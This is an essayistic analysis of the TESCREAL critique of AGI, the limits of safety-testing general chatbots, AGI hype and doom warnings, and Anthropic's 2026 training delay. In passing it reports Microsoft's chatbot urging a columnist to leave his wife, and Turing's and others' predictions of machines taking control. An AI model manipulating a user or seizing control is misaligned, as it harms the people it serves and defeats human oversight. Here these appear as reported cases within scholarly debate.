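Émile Torres's attack on longtermism became part of a larger accusation in April 2024, when Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in the online journal First Monday that the attempt to build AGI has its roots in eugenics. Eugenics was a movement to improve the human race by controlling who has children. It had its greatest influence in the early twentieth century, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws that eugenicists promoted.

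Gebru and Torres think seven movements carried eugenic ideals into the AI industry, and they coined TESCREAL, from the movements' initials, as shorthand for the group. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalls that their draft had become unmanageable because they had to list several movements whenever they mentioned someone like Nick Bostrom.

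| Movement | Main idea | Associated with |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind | Julian Huxley, 1950s; an organised movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, mostly libertarian | Max More, around 1990 |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI will transform the world, and people should help to bring it about | Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2000 |
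| Cosmism (modern) | People will merge with machines, settle space and remake the universe | Ben Goertzel, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and should act on the results | Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill and others, around 2010 |
| Longtermism | Influencing the far future for the better is a key moral priority | Oxford philosophers, 2017 |

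*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes how Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, used journalists' investigations of who funded whom, and drew on historians of eugenics and transhumanism. Their paper makes four independent claims: that the seven movements share ancestors and members, that their ideals come from eugenics, that they drive the race to AGI, and that nobody can test AGI for safety as engineers test other products.

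### Shared people and premises

The movements' leaders clearly overlap. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, later helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky called himself a singularitarian before he started LessWrong. Torres describes the overlap between longtermism and transhumanism from personal experience.

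The overlap is much less clear among ordinary members. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said on a podcast in 2024 that he had never met a cosmist, despite supposedly being allied with them. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan makes the same complaint at length in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan says effective altruists commonly worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space, and accuses Torres of treating anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all.

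James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had gone further in June 2023, when the acronym was new, calling the TESCREAL idea a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Hughes is a sociologist and a left-wing transhumanist. Hughes and Sennesh were right that the tenets are incompatible. Bell and Taillandier's history of transhumanist politics, *Cosmos-Politanism*, describes a split between Extropians, who rejected the authority of states, and transhumanists such as Bostrom, who wanted global regulation of technology. But "conspiracy theory" is unfair. Gebru and Torres rely mainly on what people wrote under their own names, and they accept that some AI researchers don't know how close their goals are to those of these movements.

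Brennan also gives the best defence of the label. Someone explaining American politics to a medieval peasant would have to start with what Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as choosing leaders by voting. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree fiercely about AI, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. An outsider unaware of these shared assumptions will find their argument baffling. On this reading, TESCREAL names a set of premises that people in one place rarely question. Torres goes further in the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, treating TESCREAL as a single movement that dates back to the early 1990s.

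### From Huxley to the laboratories

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its supporters wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and everyone else to have fewer, an approach that would take many generations. The second followed the arrival of genetic engineering, which might change people within one generation. In their account, transhumanism connects the two, because first-wave eugenicists invented it and second-wave enthusiasts revived it. Gebru told Truthdig's audience that she had expected a subtle connection and was surprised to find a direct one.

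The early part of this history is sound. Bell and Taillandier begin it after the First World War with two British scientists, both socialists. In 1924 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed growing embryos outside the womb and breeding from selected parents. He attacked other eugenicists for falsely presenting class and racial inequality as biological, but still wanted to prevent the births of an "inevitably inefficient one per cent" of the population. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined people spending their youth on dancing, poetry and love, and then having machinery grafted onto their bodies.

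The word "transhumanism" came from Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first head of UNESCO. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, reports that he sketched it in February 1951 as a new religion for the future, lectured on it that year and published an essay on it in 1957. He remained involved in eugenics after writing both texts, serving as president of the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. The 1957 essay is mostly about exploring human abilities and giving more people the conditions to develop them. Huxley also writes there that humanity should aim for quality of people rather than mere quantity, a eugenicist's phrase. He wanted "man remaining man", and the essay doesn't discuss thinking machines.

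The link from Huxley to present-day transhumanists is weaker. Dunér notes that they seldom discuss him at length, and she calls the movement's history contested. She proposes that transhumanism is a sociotechnical imaginary, meaning a shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable society to be reached through technology. In her account, this vision took shape in Huxley's mind and later groups came to hold it collectively. People can share such a vision without having read its first author. Later transhumanists more often credited FM-2030, an Iranian-American futurist born Fereidoun Esfandiary, who expected computer networks to make governments obsolete.

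From the 1990s onwards the personal connections are well documented, as the following table shows.

| Link | Evidence | What passed along it |
|---|---|---|
| Huxley to the transhumanists of the 1990s | The same word and a similar aim, but few references to him | The hope of directing human evolution |
| FM-2030 to Max More | More praised him as a pioneer | Faith in computers and individual freedom |
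| The Extropians to Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Both wrote on the Extropian mailing list | The hope of superhuman minds |
| Goertzel to DeepMind | Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worked for Goertzel and suggested the term AGI to him | The goal of building AGI |
| Yudkowsky to OpenAI | Sam Altman said Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" | Interest in AGI |
| Effective altruism to Anthropic | Several founders and early backers had ties to the movement | Worry about AI safety |

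Most of the links are real, but nobody at the end of the chain is talking about heredity. Altman's remark, which comes from Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), shows that Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI, but it is not about breeding. To connect the laboratories with eugenics, Gebru and Torres therefore need to show that some eugenic ideal survived all these steps.

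According to the TESCREAL thesis, the pursuit of AGI inherited from eugenics the habit of ranking people, and now machines, by intelligence. The best textual evidence comes from Bostrom. His 2002 paper on existential risks includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children and lower the ability of the population. This was a central fear of the first-wave eugenicists, although Bostrom thought new technology would arrive long before it could matter. In a 1990s email to the Extropian list, he had also written that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised for the email and repudiated it in January 2023.

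Gebru and Torres say such attitudes are pervasive, but their evidence for this is thinner. They collected offensive statements and pointed out that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and IQ. Torres told Truthdig's audience that once you start looking for examples, they "pop up everywhere". But anyone who searches thirty years of forum posts by thousands of people will find ugly ones, and without a similar search of, say, economists or physicists, we cannot tell whether these movements are worse than other groups. Some examples also fit the thesis badly. Torres mentions the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in the 1980s that parents should sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. Many disabled people find this abhorrent, but Singer's reasons concerned suffering and the family's interests,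 not the quality of the population's genes.

Part of the dispute is about what "eugenics" means. Torres says nobody seriously denies that transhumanism is a form of eugenics, usually called "liberal" eugenics because individuals would choose it for themselves. If eugenics means improving human traits by any technology, that is true by definition. But under that definition, calling transhumanism eugenics doesn't imply that transhumanists would do what made the old programme monstrous, such as sterilising people against their will. Torres thinks a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. That may be right, but it is a prediction about future societies and needs its own evidence.

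AI also has origins outside this lineage. McCarthy and his colleagues wrote their proposal in 1955, two years before Huxley published his essay, and by 1960 Herbert Simon was predicting machines that could do any work a man can do. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out parts of AI's history that don't fit. He added that few scholars have engaged with it seriously because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees.

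Torres replied that the concept is fairly new and increasingly used. Torres also said that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement this powerful and so often racist. Use of the term is growing. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, builds on the thesis to argue that AI safety has neglected Black people. But the paper adopts the genealogy without testing it, so it shows the thesis's influence without answering Lazar's historical objection. Gebru partly answers that objection by saying that other writers have found eugenic undertones in AI going back to McCarthy. If so, the genealogy would run through the history of intelligence testing, and Huxley would matter much less.

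### What an origin can show

Even if the whole genealogy were correct, it would not follow that AGI is impossible, undesirable or harmless. Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Galton developed the idea of statistical regression while studying heredity, and Karl Pearson, another committed eugenicist, gave correlation its modern mathematical form. Both methods work regardless of their inventors' beliefs, and researchers now use them to measure racial discrimination.

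Gebru and Torres mostly avoid the genetic fallacy, because they claim that discriminatory attitudes persist, which people can check by looking at today's movements. A reader would commit the fallacy by concluding from Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society that AI could never cause a catastrophe, because the chance of a catastrophe depends on what AI systems can do and how people use them.

Origins do matter when they lead people to an assumption that nobody has examined. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 and took their working definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 academics. The academics wrote it to defend research behind *The Bell Curve*, a book co-written by Murray, and included claims about average IQ differences between races. The definition itself, a general ability to reason, plan and learn, doesn't mention race. But its history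 is a reason to ask whether these abilities belong on a single scale and whether a machine that scores high on some of them will have the rest, which people can only answer by studying machines and people.

A history can also show who took part in a decision. *Whose Safety?* draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the "Man" for whom European thinkers claimed to speak was a particular kind of person. The paper concludes that promises to benefit all of humanity leave out Black and other marginalised people. If a few hundred people with similar schooling defined what a beneficial AI would be, others have grounds to reopen the question even if the definition is good. Because this complaint is about procedure, a company cannot answer it by showing that its model performs well.

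The origins of a belief also matter when people hold it mainly because those around them do. Someone who came to expect AGI by talking to people at rationalist parties, and has looked at no other evidence, should become less confident on learning how unrepresentative the guests were. Someone who has measured what AI systems can do has much less reason to change their mind on learning this.

### One label for opposite programmes

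The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the development of advanced AI, and Andreessen, whose Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList", according to Truthdig. Torres also includes effective accelerationism, a movement for rapid, unregulated AI development that arose partly to mock effective altruism. The two sides loathe each other. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's gate in April 2026, Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult". Yudkowsky denounced the attack but partly blamed accelerationists.

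Torres calls this a family dispute, mostly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Both sides hope that humanity's descendants will settle the galaxy, but they disagree about whether it is safe to start now. Brennan partly agrees, and told Religion News Service that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran". But Brennan also said that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect either extinction or immortality. This is hard to reconcile with Brennan's earlier essay, in which both men assume that the future will become very strange very quickly. If the newer description is right, the two sides don't share one of the premises that supposedly unites them.

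The label's breadth is useful to a historian of ideas because it explains why people who agree on so little keep arguing about the same few possibilities. But it weakens the label as an account of what drives the race to AGI, since a belief shared by people who want to build AGI and people who want to stop it can't, by itself, explain why anyone builds it. Torres's own position shows how much other beliefs matter. They think that even the best outcome of the race would eliminate our species, and Brennan notes that they support a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen.

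Gebru and Torres do have a good reply for some cases, which is that fear of AGI can lead people to build it. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, and then started a competing laboratory. *Whose Safety?* argues that the threat of apocalypse spurs people to develop AGI before anyone else does. By Altman's account, Yudkowsky's writing was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, so Yudkowsky, who now wants to stop AGI, helped start the race to build it, presumably against his wishes.

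These cases are strong evidence about how the companies began, but weaker evidence about why the race continues. Gebru and Torres point to current and former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz, who by their count have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle. But not all of that money speeds up AI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, lists as a "TESCREAL donation" a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

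There are also simpler explanations for the race to build AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* stresses the claim that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will, and describes the American government under both Biden and Trump as the industry's "chief enabler". Investors can also back AGI for profit without believing in cosmism. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, says it is pursuing AGI too, and nobody has shown that its founders got the idea from the Extropians. A fair test of the thesis would compare companies that have ties to the seven movements with companies that have none. If both kinds spend about as much and move about as fast, the movements probably influenced who founded a few important laboratories and how those founders talk more than they influenced the race as a whole.

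### Testing a system with no fixed purpose

Gebru and Torres's claim about safety testing does not depend on Huxley's writings. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they contrast systems with specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard methods, with "undefined systems" such as AGI, which "cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

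Gebru and Torres call systems such as general chatbots "unscoped", and say nobody can design appropriate tests to decide what people should and should not use them for. Engineers designing a lift can specify the heaviest load it will carry and how far it could fall, test the lift against that specification and set a weight limit. A developer of software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays can do much the same with a few thousand X-rays from the hospitals that will use it. A general chatbot has no such specification. One person will ask it for a cake recipe and another for a child's dose of medicine, and a company may connect it to its payment system.

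If a system fails in a proportion $p$ of cases, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 3,000 clean tests, a tester can be fairly confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but only if the tests are a random sample of the cases it will meet in use. The developer of the X-ray program can come close to drawing such a sample. Nobody knows what people will ask a chatbot next year, so even thousands of successful tests may be weak evidence about the uses that matter. Jaiswal adds that developers of very large models are less likely to document or understand their training data, which makes it harder to guess where the gaps are.

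Calling AGI "undefined" is a different complaint from calling it "unscoped". Globaia collects conflicting definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". A company could settle on one definition and measure its progress precisely, but the finished system would still have no list of permitted uses. Better definitions would therefore help forecasters without solving the safety problem.

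The argument is too strong if it means that testing a general system teaches us nothing. A hospital can take a general model, restrict it to summarising patients' notes and test it on that job. Laboratories can also look for particular dangers without listing every use, for instance by checking whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. But such tests find only the dangers somebody thought to look for. And when customers have to do the testing, the developer has already sold a product whose full range of possible uses nobody has checked. The narrower claim that no set of tests can show a system is safe for every possible use still holds, and it is important.

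People can accept that claim whatever they think of transhumanism. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues for specific engineering goals without relying on the eugenics genealogy, and warns that talk of generality lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for. Yudkowsky could also use the argument, since he believes nobody knows how to program an AGI that won't wipe out humanity.

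Gebru and Torres recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of AGI. A system with a narrow purpose can still do harm. The programs that Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested in 2018 only guessed people's gender from their faces, and they did it very badly for darker-skinned women. But because the task was so narrow, the two researchers could assemble a suitable set of faces, count the errors and publish a figure that the companies could not easily dispute.

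## Promises and warnings about AGI since 2022

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general chatbot. Gebru and Torres think nobody can properly test systems of this kind. ChatGPT had about 100 million users by the following February, and talk of AGI spread from specialist forums to newspapers and parliaments. The heads of AI companies promised cures and abundance, and several of them also warned that AI might kill everyone. Scholars of hype have studied both the promises and the warnings, and some critics suspect that the warnings also help sell the product.

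### Nuclear power in two countries

The idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, which Dunér applied to transhumanism, comes from research on nuclear power. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compared how the United States and South Korea had imagined that technology. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and needed "containment". The South Korean state spoke of "atoms for development" and built that aim into its science and politics.

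Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions led to very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. American officials had promised containment, which an accident suggested could fail, while South Korean officials had promised growth, which an accident abroad did not affect. South Korea kept building reactors, while American utilities ordered no new ones for about thirty years. But American orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, so the visions explain only part of why South Korea kept building and the United States did not.

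Along with a forecast, an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live and who should be in charge. Institutions back it, and their leaders perform it in public, for example in speeches and national plans.

### Four moves in two essays

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies the idea to companies. He compares two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (about 1,000 words) and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (about 10,000 words). He finds the same four rhetorical moves in both.

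"Self-exemption" is when a writer rejects the role of prophet but then prophesies anyway. Amodei writes that he dislikes hearing AI leaders talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", but then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan, cure most mental illness and help liberal democracy win permanently.

"Teleological naturalization" means presenting AGI as the next step in history rather than the result of decisions by companies and investors. Altman, for example, places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. He sums up decades of disputed research and expensive bets as "deep learning worked".

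A writer who uses "qualified acknowledgment" admits a problem but immediately presents it as part of an optimistic story. Altman, for example, accepts that AI will change jobs but says he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He adds that nobody wishes they were a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable.

Barkett calls the last move "implicit indispensability", meaning that it makes a company seem necessary without mentioning its business. Neither Altman nor Amodei discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice. Both use "we" in a way that can mean either humanity or the company.

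Altman and Amodei are competitors with very different public images, so Barkett infers that the pattern they share comes partly from their companies' position. Both firms claim authority over everyone's future, but unlike a democratic government with a nuclear programme, they do not answer to voters.

Barkett has only one clear case of self-exemption. The sentence he cites from Altman's essay concedes that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", but Altman disowns nothing there, so it is really another qualified acknowledgment. Barkett also says that the concessions don't affect either argument, but Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the time that experiments take, and uses them to explain why he expects biology to advance about ten times faster rather than a hundred.

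Two essays are also a very small sample. Barkett chose them because they belong to the same genre and appeared within weeks of each other, which makes them easy to compare but means that Amodei could have imitated Altman. Barkett accepts that imitation may explain part of the likeness, and that he has no evidence of how readers reacted. He also has no comparison group. If the head of a battery company writes about the future in the same way, we learn from the four moves about executives in general and little about AGI. Barkett suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next, but essays from other industries would be a better test.

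Amodei's later writing is a small test of Barkett's pattern. In January 2026, he opened an essay by describing humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", then complained that AI "doomerism" had often sounded like religion or science fiction (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That complaint fits the first of Barkett's moves, and the word "inevitable" fits the second. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that how dangerous it is depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He also writes openly about the race between companies. The pattern is therefore less compulsory than Barkett's title suggests.

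Critics of the industry also have imaginaries. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare Andreessen's manifesto with texts from Gebru's institute, DAIR, and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. DAIR's researchers imagine communities that share power and refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three groups treat AI's course as predetermined. That claim is hard to reconcile with DAIR's talk of refusal or MIRI's call for governments to halt or strictly regulate development. But they are right that each group has a vision of a good society, so finding an imaginary in a text is not an objection to it.

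### How ChatGPT became famous

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot, which gave false answers and flopped. ChatGPT also gave false answers, but it became the fastest-growing application in history up to then. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) reconstructs its rise from the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent men and 86 articles in the New York Times.

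Bareis identifies four building blocks. OpenAI invited users to "Ask me anything", as if ChatGPT were a store of knowledge, although it produced likely sequences of words and could not look anything up. Journalists then reported a sinister side to chatbots. In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot urged him to leave his wife. Newspapers also described the competition between AI companies as a battle. The New York Times used this language more than the executives did, and Google's head, Sundar Pichai, said that the word "race" sometimes worried him.

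The last block was talk of apocalypse and salvation. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted that sentence to the European Parliament. Bareis argues that such warnings distracted from misinformation and from the few companies that control the technology.

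Bareis makes a good case that companies cannot create hype alone, since they need journalists to spread it and an audience to enjoy it. His account explains ChatGPT's early growth less well, because the chatbot had reached 100 million users before Roose's article or either open letter spread alarm. He also includes exaggeration and implausibility in his definition of hype, so his method cannot show whether the promises were implausible.

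He also lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the influential figures behind the hype. He advises critics to challenge a promoter's right to speak rather than the promoter's factual claims. Critics who followed this advice could not tell false warnings from true ones.

### Promises with dates

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains why excitement about AGI has not faded as hype usually does. Ordinary hype creates a sense that an opportunity will soon close, and people lose interest when the product disappoints them. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now and investors can stay hopeful for decades.

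Belsunces Gonçalves describes nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the promise of AGI open. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The others concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. A promoter in trouble over one of these can change the promise without withdrawing it. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI by a profit of at least $100 billion, which a company could earn without matching human intelligence.

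This is a useful account of vague promises, but AGI's promoters have also given dates, and his paper includes several. The table adds a date from von der Leyen, which Bareis quotes.

| Promise | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg: a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028 | 2011 | Due in about two years |
| Altman: superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | September 2024 | 2,000 days end in March 2030, and 5,000 in June 2038 |
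| Amodei: powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | October 2024 | In January 2026 he said it could be two years away |
| Altman: AI agents will soon join the workforce | January 2025 | True of programming at AI companies |
| Von der Leyen: AI will approach human reasoning in 2026 | May 2025 | Largely true of mathematics, but the wording is vague |
| Demis Hassabis of DeepMind: AGI will begin to arrive in 2030 | June 2025 | Not yet due |

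A promise can include a date and still be impossible to check. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, reported that Altman wrote only that superintelligence was "possible" in that time and that it might take longer. Even its absence in 2038 would not prove him wrong. Amodei's "as early as 2026" has the same weakness. In January 2026, Semafor reported that he thought such AI could be two years away, which moved the early end of his range without contradicting his earlier claim.

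The promise about agents is easier to check because people can observe the work agents do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that models could barely program four years earlier and now produce most of the code at the big AI developers. He has an interest in saying so, but thousands of programmers would know if it were false. Von der Leyen's critics accused her of hype, but AI systems proved famous open theorems in 2026. Belsunces Gonçalves's view that deep hype often continues "without delivering tangible progress" therefore fits AGI less well than when he wrote, although the broadest promises are still as vague as he says.

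### Do warnings advertise the product?

Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay on technology criticism to describe criticism that accepts a promoter's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. An example would be a critic who hears a company boast that its advertisements can control what people buy and, without asking whether the advertisements work, warns that the company controls people's minds.

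Vinsel later extended this complaint, which resembles one of Nordmann's, to the choice of research topics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary of his 2024 argument, describes scholars who denounce the harms of technology but prefer to study newly hyped inventions that few people use yet. This objection to AI research is weaker now that chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, but it still applies to a scholar who studies only superintelligence.

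Others suspect the sellers' motives. Vice, introducing a podcast with Vinsel, suggested that people say a technology could ruin us all when they are selling something. By this reasoning, a machine that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, so investors will want a share of it and customers will want to use it. The warning also makes the seller look responsible.

If this explains most warnings of catastrophe, we would expect companies to warn loudest when they are raising money, and to avoid acting on a warning if that would lose them sales or put them behind competitors. We would also expect people who want to damage a company to avoid repeating its warnings, since repeating them would give it free publicity, and people with nothing to sell to warn rarely.

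If warnings about AI come from sincere belief in the danger, we would expect to see costly precautions, and warnings from people who don't profit from AI. An executive may believe a warning and also notice that it attracts investors.

The timing of Altman's essay fits poorly with the theory that warnings about AI are advertising. TechSpot pointed out that the essay appeared while OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion. In it, Altman wrote about abundance and said very little about danger. This is only one case, but it suggests that promises are the more obvious form of advertising.

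### Three events of 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (making it behave as intended) and its security against theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, connects the announcement to Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown. Bareis had written that no company paused after the letters of 2023. That was true of the period he studied, but at least one company has since delayed its work.

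Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley noted that Anthropic had taken other expensive steps, including moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

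The delay is evidence against the theory that companies never give anything up to act on their warnings. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely an insincere company would be to do the same. Suppose that a sincere company would delay in half of such situations, and one that only wanted to look careful would delay in a fifth. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 71 per cent confident that the company is sincere ($0.5 / 0.7$). If the insincere company would delay in two fifths of cases, the figure is only 56 per cent ($0.5 / 0.9$). The lower figure is plausible because a reputation for caution helps a company sell to banks and governments.

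Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the announcement. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised a record sum of more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. News of the delay came too late to help sell those shares, though years of talk about safety may have helped.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* makes that accusation directly. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published it the day before the sale. It says that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that they included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who believes that self-improving AI would probably kill everyone,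 and Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist.

The statement supports part of the marketing charge and undermines the rest. People who know Anthropic well believe that it profits from looking safe. But a reputation for safety is different from a claim that the product might end the world, and many signatories think the danger is real. If warnings of catastrophe were good publicity, the Center for AI Safety would have been helping Anthropic by repeating one just before investors bought shares. The record sale doesn't show whether such warnings help, because nobody knows how much Anthropic would have raised without the statement. Some signatories run competing AI companies and may gain if Anthropic loses trust.

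In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety.

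This self-interest theory makes more economic sense than the advertising theory, because rivals that slow down together can spend less on research without losing customers to one another. It predicts that companies will want a joint slowdown but refuse to slow down alone. Amodei's request for an exemption fits that prediction, but Anthropic's delay does not. The request also fits sincere concern, since one company's pause achieves little if the others carry on. The suit's allegations are unproven, but it shows that talk of slowing down can bring legal trouble as well as good publicity.

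Self-interest does not easily explain warnings from people with nothing to sell. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, decades before chatbots were sold commercially. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Soares does have something to gain from alarm, since he depends on donations and has published a book on the subject, but he wants governments to ban the technology that his warnings supposedly advertise.

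Companies can profit from warnings about AI, but the theory that such warnings are advertising cannot explain those from Turing, Hinton or Soares. Their independence doesn't make them right, since people with no financial interest in a technology can still misjudge it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk and fears catastrophe, makes a complaint similar to that of Barkett, a scholar of rhetoric. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is frustrated that Amodei always begins with AI's great potential and asserts, without much argument, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Both critics object to Amodei's reassurance, and that reassurance is hard to explain if alarm is what sells.

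### What the money shows

In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI. Belsunces Gonçalves reports that by April 2025 OpenAI was raising up to $40 billion in a single round, then the largest for a private technology start-up. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), five American companies had made that much in future commitments by late October, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists 2026 spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that add up to about $740 billion.

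We can estimate what those four companies need in return. If everything they buy lasts six years and they want to earn 10 per cent a year, they must recover

$$740 \times \frac{0.1}{1 - 1.1^{-6}} \approx 170$$

billion dollars a year, after running costs, for six years. Buildings last longer than chips, so the true figure is probably lower, but each further year of spending adds to it. They could earn this from ordinary products without anyone building AGI. They could also fail to earn it in a world that has AGI, if competition drives prices down, as it did for the companies that laid fibre in the 1990s.

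The spending makes further progress more likely, because it buys computers and creates commitments that companies cannot easily abandon, as van Lente's account of promises would predict. It also shows that well-informed people expect large revenues, but it reveals less about how likely they think AGI is. An investor who sees a 5 per cent chance of a hundredfold return would get back five times her money on average, so she may sensibly invest even if she thinks the promise will probably fail.

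Low spending can also give a misleading impression of how confident a company is in its forecasts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei was asked whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for a company that expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. A company can be sure of the technology and still limit its spending, because if the revenue comes a year later than planned, it may go bankrupt before the technology arrives.

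## Why AI-risk researchers and their critics seldom engage

AI-risk researchers and social theorists mostly publish in different places, depend on different funders and seldom answer each other. Mowshowitz and Barkett, for example, made similar complaints about Amodei separately. The best measurement of the divide covers only AI safety and AI ethics, and the headline figures overstate the gap between those two fields.

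### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1 per cent of the co-author links they counted joined two people in the same camp, safety or ethics. If people ignored the division, we would expect about half, since the camps are of similar size. The study began with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller searched these for 114 keywords typical of safety research, such as "loss of control", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers mainly about something else, leaving 6,442.

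The method probably exaggerates the separation. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors, who share at least one paper, tend to get the same label whatever they think of the other camp. By definition, someone who has used only safety keywords cannot have written a paper with someone who has used only ethics keywords. The 83.1 per cent figure therefore depends on how the calculation assigned authors who had used both to a camp, and these were 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with more than one paper.

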